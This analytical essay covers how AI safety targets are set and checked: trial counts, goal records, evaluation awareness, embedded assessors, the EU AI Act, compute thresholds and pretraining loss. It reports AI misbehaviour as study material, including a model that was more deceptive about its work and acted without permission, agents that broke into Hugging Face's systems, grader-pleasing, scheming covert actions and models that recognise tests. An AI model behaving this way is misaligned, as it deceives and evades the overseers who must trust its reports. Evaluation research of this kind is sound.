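Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. If the graders are all too strict, every company's grade would be lower, but the order wouldn't necessarily change. The ranking is therefore somewhat better supported than the headline that no company earned more than a C+.

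Mistral did object to the ranking, telling Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. One indicator does measure whether a developer stops users from removing safeguards by further training, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But Mistral also had no safety framework, which it could have published alongside its weights.

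EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, raised similar complaints about an earlier composite, Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. EleutherAI argued that the index's weighting favoured things companies can easily fix on paper without changing much.

Other indexes rank the companies differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' written safety commitments on 65 criteria and put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch, which covered more than written commitments, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Each result may be correct for what it measures, but "safest company" has no single meaning that would show which ranking is right.

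The index may still change behaviour. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that it already affects discussions inside companies, though he is not a neutral source. Better evidence comes from an older index of technology companies' respect for digital rights. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a researcher who interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups found that that index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information.

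It is harder to tell whether the companies have improved. OpenAI scored 1.32 in the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), almost a point less than in 2026. But that edition had 42 indicators, so some of the gain may come from changes to the index.

### Whether the total should be a target

Once each property has its own minimum score, a target for the overall score adds little. If a developer meets that target while missing a minimum, the overall score hides a failure. If every minimum is 65 and the target average is 75, the developer has a reason to exceed the minimums, but it will look for the extra points wherever they are easiest to gain, which may mean raising an accuracy score that was already good enough. A target for trustworthiness as customers perceive it would be worse, since a warmer tone might be enough to meet it.

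Buyers and regulators can reasonably reply that they have to make one decision. A hospital must either buy a system or not, and its managers may not have time to interpret 37 indicators. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, makes a version of this argument about EU regulation, which requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially. He imagines a hospital's triage system that its developer retrains every night for a month while also adding fairness constraints. Somebody has to decide whether it is still the system that passed the original assessment. Ferrario proposes a "trustworthiness level", a single number that combines many requirements and lets a supervisor follow the system over time.

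Such a number is useful as a warning, but Ferrario also wants it to help decide whether two systems count as the same. His criterion is that they have the same function, the same set of requirements and the same level of trustworthiness. With 40% of the weight on accuracy and 30% on each of the others, systems A and B both score 75. If they also had the same function, they would count as identical despite a 20-point gap in robustness. A weighted average can't prevent this, but minimum scores or a different formula could.

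In another of his examples, a vendor offers two border-control systems with the same accuracy and charges much more for the faster one, citing its higher score on "system operational adequacy", a summary index the vendor designed. The officials object that the extra speed is worth nothing to them because passengers are standing in a queue anyway.

A buyer can get a short answer about a system's trustworthiness without averaging its scores. The seller reports whether the system met the minimum for each property, has an outside judge sign the report, and attaches the separate scores. The buyer rejects any system that missed a minimum and applies its own weights to the scores of the others. A regulator deciding only which systems may enter the market can check the minimums alone, because it doesn't have to rank the systems that pass.

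## Setting the threshold and judging whether it was met

A buyer who rejects every system below a minimum score has to be able to explain why the minimum is 65 and not 60. The bank also needs a reason for its limit of 20 wrong answers in 2,000, and so far it has none. It could base a limit on the harm it is willing to accept, how well people or an earlier system do the same job, or what its developers can achieve by the deadline.

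### Where the number comes from

The bank can start from *acceptable harm* by estimating how many people each failure rate would affect. If the assistant will answer 100,000 questions about fees a month, and the bank is prepared to find and compensate 200 misinformed customers a month, the limit is 0.2%, five times as strict as the 1% in the bank's goal. This is the best method in principle, because it bases the limit on what happens to customers and tightens it as the assistant answers more questions.

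But somebody has to state how many misinformed customers are acceptable, and few people will state such a number for worse harms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, includes recommendations for developers whose models could help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. It recommends that these developers make a strong argument that small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This sets a limit on harm but uses the word "significantly" instead of a number.

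A *baseline* avoids this decision. If the bank's staff quote the wrong fee in 1.2% of their chats, the bank can require the assistant to do at least as well on the same questions. Customers already live with that error rate, so the limit is easy to defend. The comparison can still make the assistant look better than it is, because different employees make different mistakes, while an assistant that misreads one line of the fee table may misinform every customer who asks about that fee.

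An earlier model is an easier baseline to use, and a comparison with it can be enough to stop a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could see that this was a step backwards without first deciding how much deception is acceptable.

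A baseline set by the previous version moves with each new version, so small declines can add up. If, to allow for measurement error, each version may be up to 0.2 percentage points worse than the last, the fifth new version can be a full point worse than the original. A baseline tied to fixed dates can't drift this way. For example, Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into one.

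The third method bases the threshold on what is *achievable*. If the bank's last three prototypes had error rates of 1.4%, 1.1% and 0.9%, its developers might aim for 0.8% by June. People work harder for a target they think they can reach, and soon ignore one that everybody expects to miss. But the developers know better than anyone what they can achieve, and they have a reason to understate it. An achievable error rate may also be too high for the customers.

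The bank can use all three for different decisions. It should use acceptable harm to decide whether to launch the assistant, and a comparison with the previous version to decide whether to release an update. The achievable rate can guide the work in between. If the developers can't get below 0.9% and the bank can accept only 0.2%, the bank should delay the launch or limit the assistant to the simplest fees.

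### How many trials a threshold needs

A strict limit also needs a large test. A system that fails each independent trial with probability *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. If a system with a failure rate *p* at the limit should have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures, the tester needs at least about 3/*p* trials, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. Conversely, *n* trials without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n*.

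| Claim: fewer than | Trials needed, all without failure | Failures in ten million conversations at exactly that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 100 | about 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 failure in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 failure in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 failure in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 10 |

After 30,000 trials without a failure, a developer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but a system at that rate would fail 1,000 times in ten million conversations. That might be tolerable if each failure means misquoting a fee, but not if it means giving usable help with a nerve agent. The true rate could be far below the upper bound, but the test can't show that.

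A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 20,000 conversations, half the claimed rate, would pass 30,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would have to fail no more than about once in 285,000 conversations. The tester can make good systems more likely to pass by running more trials and allowing a few failures. For the same claim, a test that allows one failure needs about 47,400 trials, and one that allows two needs about 63,000.

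The tester has to choose one of these designs in advance. If the developer may repeat the 30,000 trials after every failed test, a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time and a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The bank's rule that a failed assistant must be tested on new questions does not remove this problem, so the bank should also limit the number of retests or make each one larger.

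Thirty thousand trials may also provide much less evidence than they seem to. If a tester sends the same 300 prompts 100 times each and the system nearly always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the evidence is closer to that from 300 trials, which supports a claim of 1 in 100. A tester whose grader misses a fifth of all failures also needs more clean results, about 37,500 instead of 30,000.

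### What became of Anthropic's published goals

Anthropic's own safety goals are a useful record of what happens after a company publishes targets with dates. In February 2026, Anthropic set the first goals of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and it has logged changes to them since. Anthropic's *Previous goals* is an archive of the original wording, so anyone can compare the plans with the reported results:

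| Goal | Original date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; in May, the company decided against a follow-up goal |
| Begin one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| List what an extremely secure research environment would need, with costs | 15 May 2026 | New date of 30 September; "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
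| Build a prototype that proves which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 |

Ten days before the deadline for its secure research environment, Anthropic moved the date, saying it wanted to put the resources into more urgent security improvements. This is a respectable reason, and the public log lets others judge it.

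The wording of a goal can also change. Claude's Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The company originally promised to update the public version within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July, it changed the deadline to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it also means the 90 days start later.

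#### The red-teaming goal

Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, the programs that block help with biological weapons. It wanted an internal method that would match or exceed the "collective abilities" of all these participants. By October, Anthropic had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran between 20 April and 11 September. The comparison used eight questions from the bounties on each of three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 tests. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

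This strong result came almost three months early, but the 24 comparisons cover only eight questions, each used three times. If those eight were a random sample of the questions that matter, finding no human win among them would still be consistent with people winning on up to 31% of the others. The original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only the biological classifiers.

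Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and graded it. The test was whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties, and the company reported that they were. It plans to publish more detail. An outside grader could have picked the questions and checked the winning jailbreaks, as the outside firm does for the bank. Success means only that Anthropic has a better way to find holes in its classifiers, and it still has to close them.

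#### The goal on Claude's Constitution

This goal had several parts, and Anthropic reported mixed results. It kept the public Constitution up to date and assessed its models' behaviour against it. It also tested its alignment arguments on models with planted flaws, though "not as extensively" as it had intended.

The most interesting part concerned interpretability, which Anthropic wanted to use in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Many interpretability tools have failed this same comparison with a simple baseline. In February the company had only moderate confidence in this part. In October it reported that interpretability had become important to its assessments and that all recent system cards included evidence from it. This shows that Anthropic used interpretability, but not that it revealed anything the behavioural tests had missed.

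Anthropic also checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews hadn't caught, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a later re-run again flagged nothing. Stopping may have been a sensible saving, but Anthropic could first have planted a few conflicting examples in the data to see whether the check would find them.

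The company retired the whole goal 18 days after its target date, saying it wanted to think about which goals work best for alignment. It kept only the promise to update the public document.

#### Goals or commitments

Axios' article on the AI Safety Index described AI companies as retreating from their safety pledges. Critics can fairly object that a goal that a company can drop is not a pledge. Anthropic itself, in its scaling policy, calls the contents of its roadmap "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Missing a goal has no fixed consequence, although the company has to discuss missed goals in its regular risk reports.

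Anthropic gives several reasons for this approach. Many of the goals need departments to cooperate, and it hopes a public date will be a "forcing function" for this. It wants other developers to publish goals too. It has found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, and argues that one company can't guarantee the industry's safety alone. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it.

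These reasons are convincing for research goals, since nobody can promise a discovery by 1 October. They are less convincing for routine work that a company can choose to do, such as checking training data. Even when a company can't guarantee success, it can commit to letting somebody else judge whether it succeeded. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", such as whether the red-teaming system is better than the bounty hunters.

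### How a measure decays once it is a target

If a developer works towards a test for long enough, the results can mislead even an honest grader without anyone cheating. Suppose the bank's developers build 20 versions of the assistant, all with a true error rate of 1%, and run each on the same 2,000 questions. The average version will get 20 wrong, but the best will get only about 12 wrong, by luck. If the developers pick that version, they will report an error rate of 0.6%, but its error rate on new questions will still be about 1%.

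Developers can also train a model on the test questions or close imitations of them. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that MLCommons, a consortium that runs benchmarks, built its AILuminate safety test with reserve prompts so that it can rotate them. In a confidential biosecurity test, the evaluator could hide its prompts from Google, and the secure computation took just over a minute.

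Keeping test questions secret helps less if training changes what a model tries to do. In *reinforcement learning*, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to please graders instead of learning to do the tasks well. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured graders' preferences over users' instructions as this training went on. Such a model could do well on questions it has never seen, as long as it can guess what the grader will reward.

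#### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make scores misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of a developer's tests, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. If the next version recognises 98% of them, the measured rate falls to about 0.2%. The developer would report a threefold improvement, but the model would still misbehave in 5% of conversations with customers.

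*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which would account for some of the roughly thirtyfold drop.

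Those models are old now, but the problem remains. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of the company's research, includes a study of how agents' behaviour differs between safety tests and real use. In another study on the list, models' reasoning about monitoring and rewards appeared to come from several overlapping processes, so developers probably can't remove it by suppressing just one. Anthropic declines to guarantee in its scaling policy that it can keep sabotage risk low, because future models may be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

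A tester can leave out of the count any trials that the model recognised as tests. If a model gets through 30,000 trials without a failure but recognises 90% of them as tests, only 3,000 are evidence about its behaviour in real use. Those 3,000 support a claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. This correction is only as accurate as the estimate of how many tests the model recognised, and a model may recognise a test without writing so in its reasoning.

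OpenAI now recommends that developers track this recognition during training and set thresholds that block a run, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It also wants to keep models' written reasoning away from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the models to hide it. Developers can also build tests from real conversations, as in the bank's accuracy goal, because these give the model fewer clues.

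The scores still have some value, though. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly on the company's own alignment tests. The model would have passed if training had taught it to beat those tests completely.

### Claims precise enough to check

An outside judge can guard against some of these faults, but only if the developer has made a definite claim. Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing about the risk that people lose control of AI systems, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the discussion about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies has started too early. She helped write a report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

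She argues that companies' claims about this risk are too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them, so auditors are left with nothing definite to audit.

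Cotra therefore proposes that companies and outside investigators first produce far more evidence, testing hypotheses in various ways as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy the safeguards that work, which they can rarely learn about in private because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists with no stake in faster development could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

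She is right about loss of control, where a claim like "our monitoring is adequate" has no agreed test. Her argument applies much less to properties that already have usable measures. The bank's claim of at most 20 wrong answers in 2,000, for example, is precise enough to audit now.

Publishing everything would also conflict with keeping test questions secret. An evaluator can publish its methods, its results and the questions it will not use again, while keeping other questions secret for the next test. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to keep some things confidential. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not publish its prompts or code.

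### Safety cases

For very rare failures, no one can run enough trials, so a judge has to assess an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Suppose the bank lets its assistant make payments and wants fewer than one unauthorised payment per million conversations. Testing this directly would take three million clean trials. The bank could instead show that the assistant attempts an unauthorised payment in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, which takes 30,000 clean trials, and that a separate filter misses fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts, which takes 300. Multiplying the two limits gives one in a million.

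The argument depends on the assumption that the two failures are independent. A clever message that fools the assistant may also fool the filter, so the filter could miss half of the messages that get past the assistant. A good judge would spend most of their time examining that assumption, whereas an ordinary benchmark score would not show that the bank had made it. Each limit also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the bank can be only about 90% confident in both.

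OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and several other incidents. The company wants developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It would like this documentation to reach the level of a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" because each gain in AI capability brings complexity that aircraft and reactors don't have.

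According to the guidelines described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

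Under these rules, a veto stops the work, a consequence that Anthropic's roadmap lacks. But every reviewer on that list works for the company whose run they would be stopping. The guidelines also cover only this stage of training, not deployment. thezvi thought full implementation would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but wasn't sure it would be enough.

By the time it published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

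### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Two days earlier, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company had announced agreements with four outside organisations. Anthropic had promised in September to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had followed with a promise of "employee-like access". The agreements differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
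|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its own tests may have missed | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
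| Goodfire | Training runs, using interpretability tools | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

The access is deeper than outside testers usually get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work on site.

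Giving assessors more time should help. According to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026), the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

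Apollo Research's assignment also partly meets Cotra's demand for checkable claims. thezvi reports that Apollo will assess four claims, including that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single confirmed attempt would disprove that. The claim that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion is also testable, for instance with planted examples. The claim that "strong" tests don't elicit subversion seems harder to disprove, because OpenAI could always reply that the test was unrealistic.

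#### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently.

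Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. If the gap appears in the logs, Apollo Research can report it. If it doesn't, and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo Research can disclose that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn about the monitor. Without the right to disclose those limits, a report with the worst evidence removed could look like one that found no problems. Transluce's terms are stricter in one respect, because it can't share results about internal-only models with the public.

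#### The objections

The main complaint is that these arrangements still give assessors less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and if other employees approach it, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

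Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. He has reason to be angry with OpenAI, but he had also been its technical contact for outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it fired the three for inappropriately sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make other employees reluctant to talk.

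Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams, and notes that METR's assignment is narrower than the one it proposed in October. Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its work, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but thezvi still thinks the arrangement looks like contract work.

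OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step, and that seems right. Six people with four months and access to training data are likely to find things a benchmark would miss.

However, thezvi points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important of thezvi's points for judging whether a developer has met its goals. The assessors can discover problems, but nobody has asked them to judge whether the company's conduct meets a threshold.

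Anthropic's scaling policy has better rules for choosing a judge. Reviewers of its risk reports can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They can publish anything except confidential information. But the policy requires such a review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and omits information that matters for judging the risk, and the company's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether a report meets those conditions.

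The bank can avoid most of these disputes because its secrets are less sensitive. It can pay the outside firm the same fee whatever the result, let the firm question any employee and read any log, and give up the right to edit the verdict. If the firm gets most of its income from the bank, the bank should hire a different one.

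## Agreeing targets across developers

The bank can hold itself to a limit of 20 wrong answers in 2,000, or 1%, because it controls the launch date and the contract with the outside firm. Suppose a rival bank adopts the same limit. Both banks' assistants get 0.5% of simple questions and 3% of questions about exceptions wrong, but exceptions make up 10% of the questions at the first bank and 40% at the rival. The first bank's assistant gets 0.75% of all its questions wrong and passes. The rival's gets 1.5% wrong and fails, although the two are equally accurate on each type of question.

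The banks could solve this by testing both assistants on the same mix of questions. That is harder for AI developers, because their products differ more than two fee assistants do. A test for coding agents is little help to a buyer judging a chatbot that people mostly use for company.

### Secrecy, competition law and the cost of going first

The rival bank can't check the first bank's result without seeing the questions, which come from private conversations with customers. AI developers have similar reasons for secrecy, and sharing some of their measurements would also show competitors how far ahead they are.

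American and European competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. It usually lets two banks agree on how to count their AI assistants' wrong answers, but if they agreed that neither would launch an assistant before September, a regulator might treat them as a cartel. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier, whereas AI developers would be trying to reduce a danger. But developers who agree to hold back a more capable model are still withholding a better product, and they can't be sure a court would accept their reasons.

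If only one developer adopts a strict target, it may lose customers to the others. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market listing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches.

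The loss may be smaller if competitors depend on copying the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. If American labs held back their models for six months, Chinese labs would have only older models to learn from, so the gap might barely change. The estimate is rough, and it wouldn't reassure an American lab whose main competitor is also American.

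### What the EU's AI Act requires

A law can address the disadvantage of acting first by placing the same burden on every developer. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive now wants federal legislation for this reason. But lawmakers also have to decide what to measure.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. The bank's fee assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but its loan-scoring system would. Article 15 sets these main requirements:

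- The system has to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life.
- The provider has to state the level of accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use.
- The system has to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If it keeps learning after launch, the provider has to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data.
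- The system has to resist attackers who try to alter its behaviour, for instance by tampering with its training data or crafting inputs that cause mistakes.

The EU AI Act sets no numerical targets for these requirements. Providers must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

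The duty to state accuracy is useful, but the provider can choose a flattering metric. If 5% of the bank's applicants would fail to repay, a provider could truthfully declare 95% accuracy for a system that approves everyone and so never catches a bad loan. A better rule would make every provider report the share of bad loans its system catches and the share of good applicants it turns away.

The Act leaves such details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the Commission cited the lack of standards when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital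 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even when finished, the standard on accuracy and robustness may not include a pass mark, because no single error rate suits both a system that sorts CVs and one that looks for tumours. It will probably set out how providers should choose, test and report their own limits, which would still make their claims easier to compare.

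### A legal threshold that models can slip under

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a number to determine which models they cover, rather than to set a target for those models. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Future of Life Institute had suggested training compute as a proxy in 2023, when people asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

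Training computation is becoming a less reliable proxy for capability because better training methods now let developers get more capability from the same computation. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and adds that Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had warned that lawmakers were relying on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to other ways of improving their models.

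A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover more models for a while, but it has the same weakness. If methods become ten times more efficient, a model that once needed 10^26 operations needs only 10^25.

### One test for everyone

A common test puts the same questions to every developer's model without requiring developers to show one another their models. The best-developed example for safety is AILuminate, from the consortium MLCommons. Its first version, described in *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice. It has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps secret. Automated evaluators decide whether each response violates the test's written standard.

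The grade compares the share of a system's responses that violate the standard with the same share for a reference system based on openly available models. For illustration, the last column uses a share of 4% for the reference system.

| Grade | Rule | Violating responses, if the reference has 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 2% |
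| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 6% to 12% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 12% |

This gives buyers a threshold they can copy into a contract. A school could require "Very Good" from every supplier, and no supplier could object that a rival had chosen easier prompts.

Most of the grades still depend only on how a system compares with others. If MLCommons adopted a safer reference system that violates the standard in 2% of responses, a system with a violation rate of 3.5% would drop from "Good" to "Fair" without having changed. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, of fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 responses.

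AILuminate shares two weaknesses with many other safety tests. Its first version uses only single messages, and a system that refuses everything would earn an "Excellent". MLCommons can give a system a bad grade, but someone else has to decide whether a system graded "Fair" may launch.

### Agreements among developers

Developers already set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but each sets its own, so two companies can both report that a model is below the threshold for biological weapons while using different thresholds. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains that some developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance, in published safety frameworks that link test results to decisions about development and release.

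In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed a standards body for the industry. The body could maintain a shared test and revise its threshold, which no company can do for its rivals. Competition law would be less of an obstacle if outsiders could join and the body dealt only with test methods. An agreement among members to slow down whenever a test showed a certain result would make competition law a greater obstacle.

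Two months later, the companies began arguing publicly about which measure might trigger such a slowdown, starting with the number developers use to track pretraining.

### Pachocki's case for pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of capability. A language model processes text in small pieces called *tokens* and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 0.11 if it was 90%. The pretraining loss is the average loss per token over text that the model has not trained on. The exponential of this average is the *perplexity*, so Pachocki also calls the loss "log-perplexity".

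OpenAI measures it mainly on its own internal code. Pachocki linked several values to what models at that level could do. The second column, computed from the loss, shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token.

| Loss | Typical probability | Model and ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
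| 0.76 | 47% | A 2026 model: groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | A future model: further abilities, which Pachocki says he can't predict |

Differences in loss look small, but they apply to every token in a long text. Pachocki argues that the loss has stayed informative while ordinary benchmarks have not. Most tests used for GPT-3 were too easy for GPT-4, and GPT-2 would score close to zero on today's tests. Developers can also measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins, when they can still choose not to continue.

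Pachocki's urgency comes from the mathematics results. OpenAI had given its models open problems for more than a year, and solutions began to arrive one after another once it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He expects AI to speed up alignment research too, but probably not enough to keep pace.

He therefore proposed common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He didn't say where the first limit should be.

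#### The weaknesses Pachocki listed

Pachocki pointed out four problems with his own measure. Developers use different test texts and different training data, both of which make their losses hard to compare. The loss doesn't correspond to a task anybody cares about. It also misses improvements made after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering the loss.

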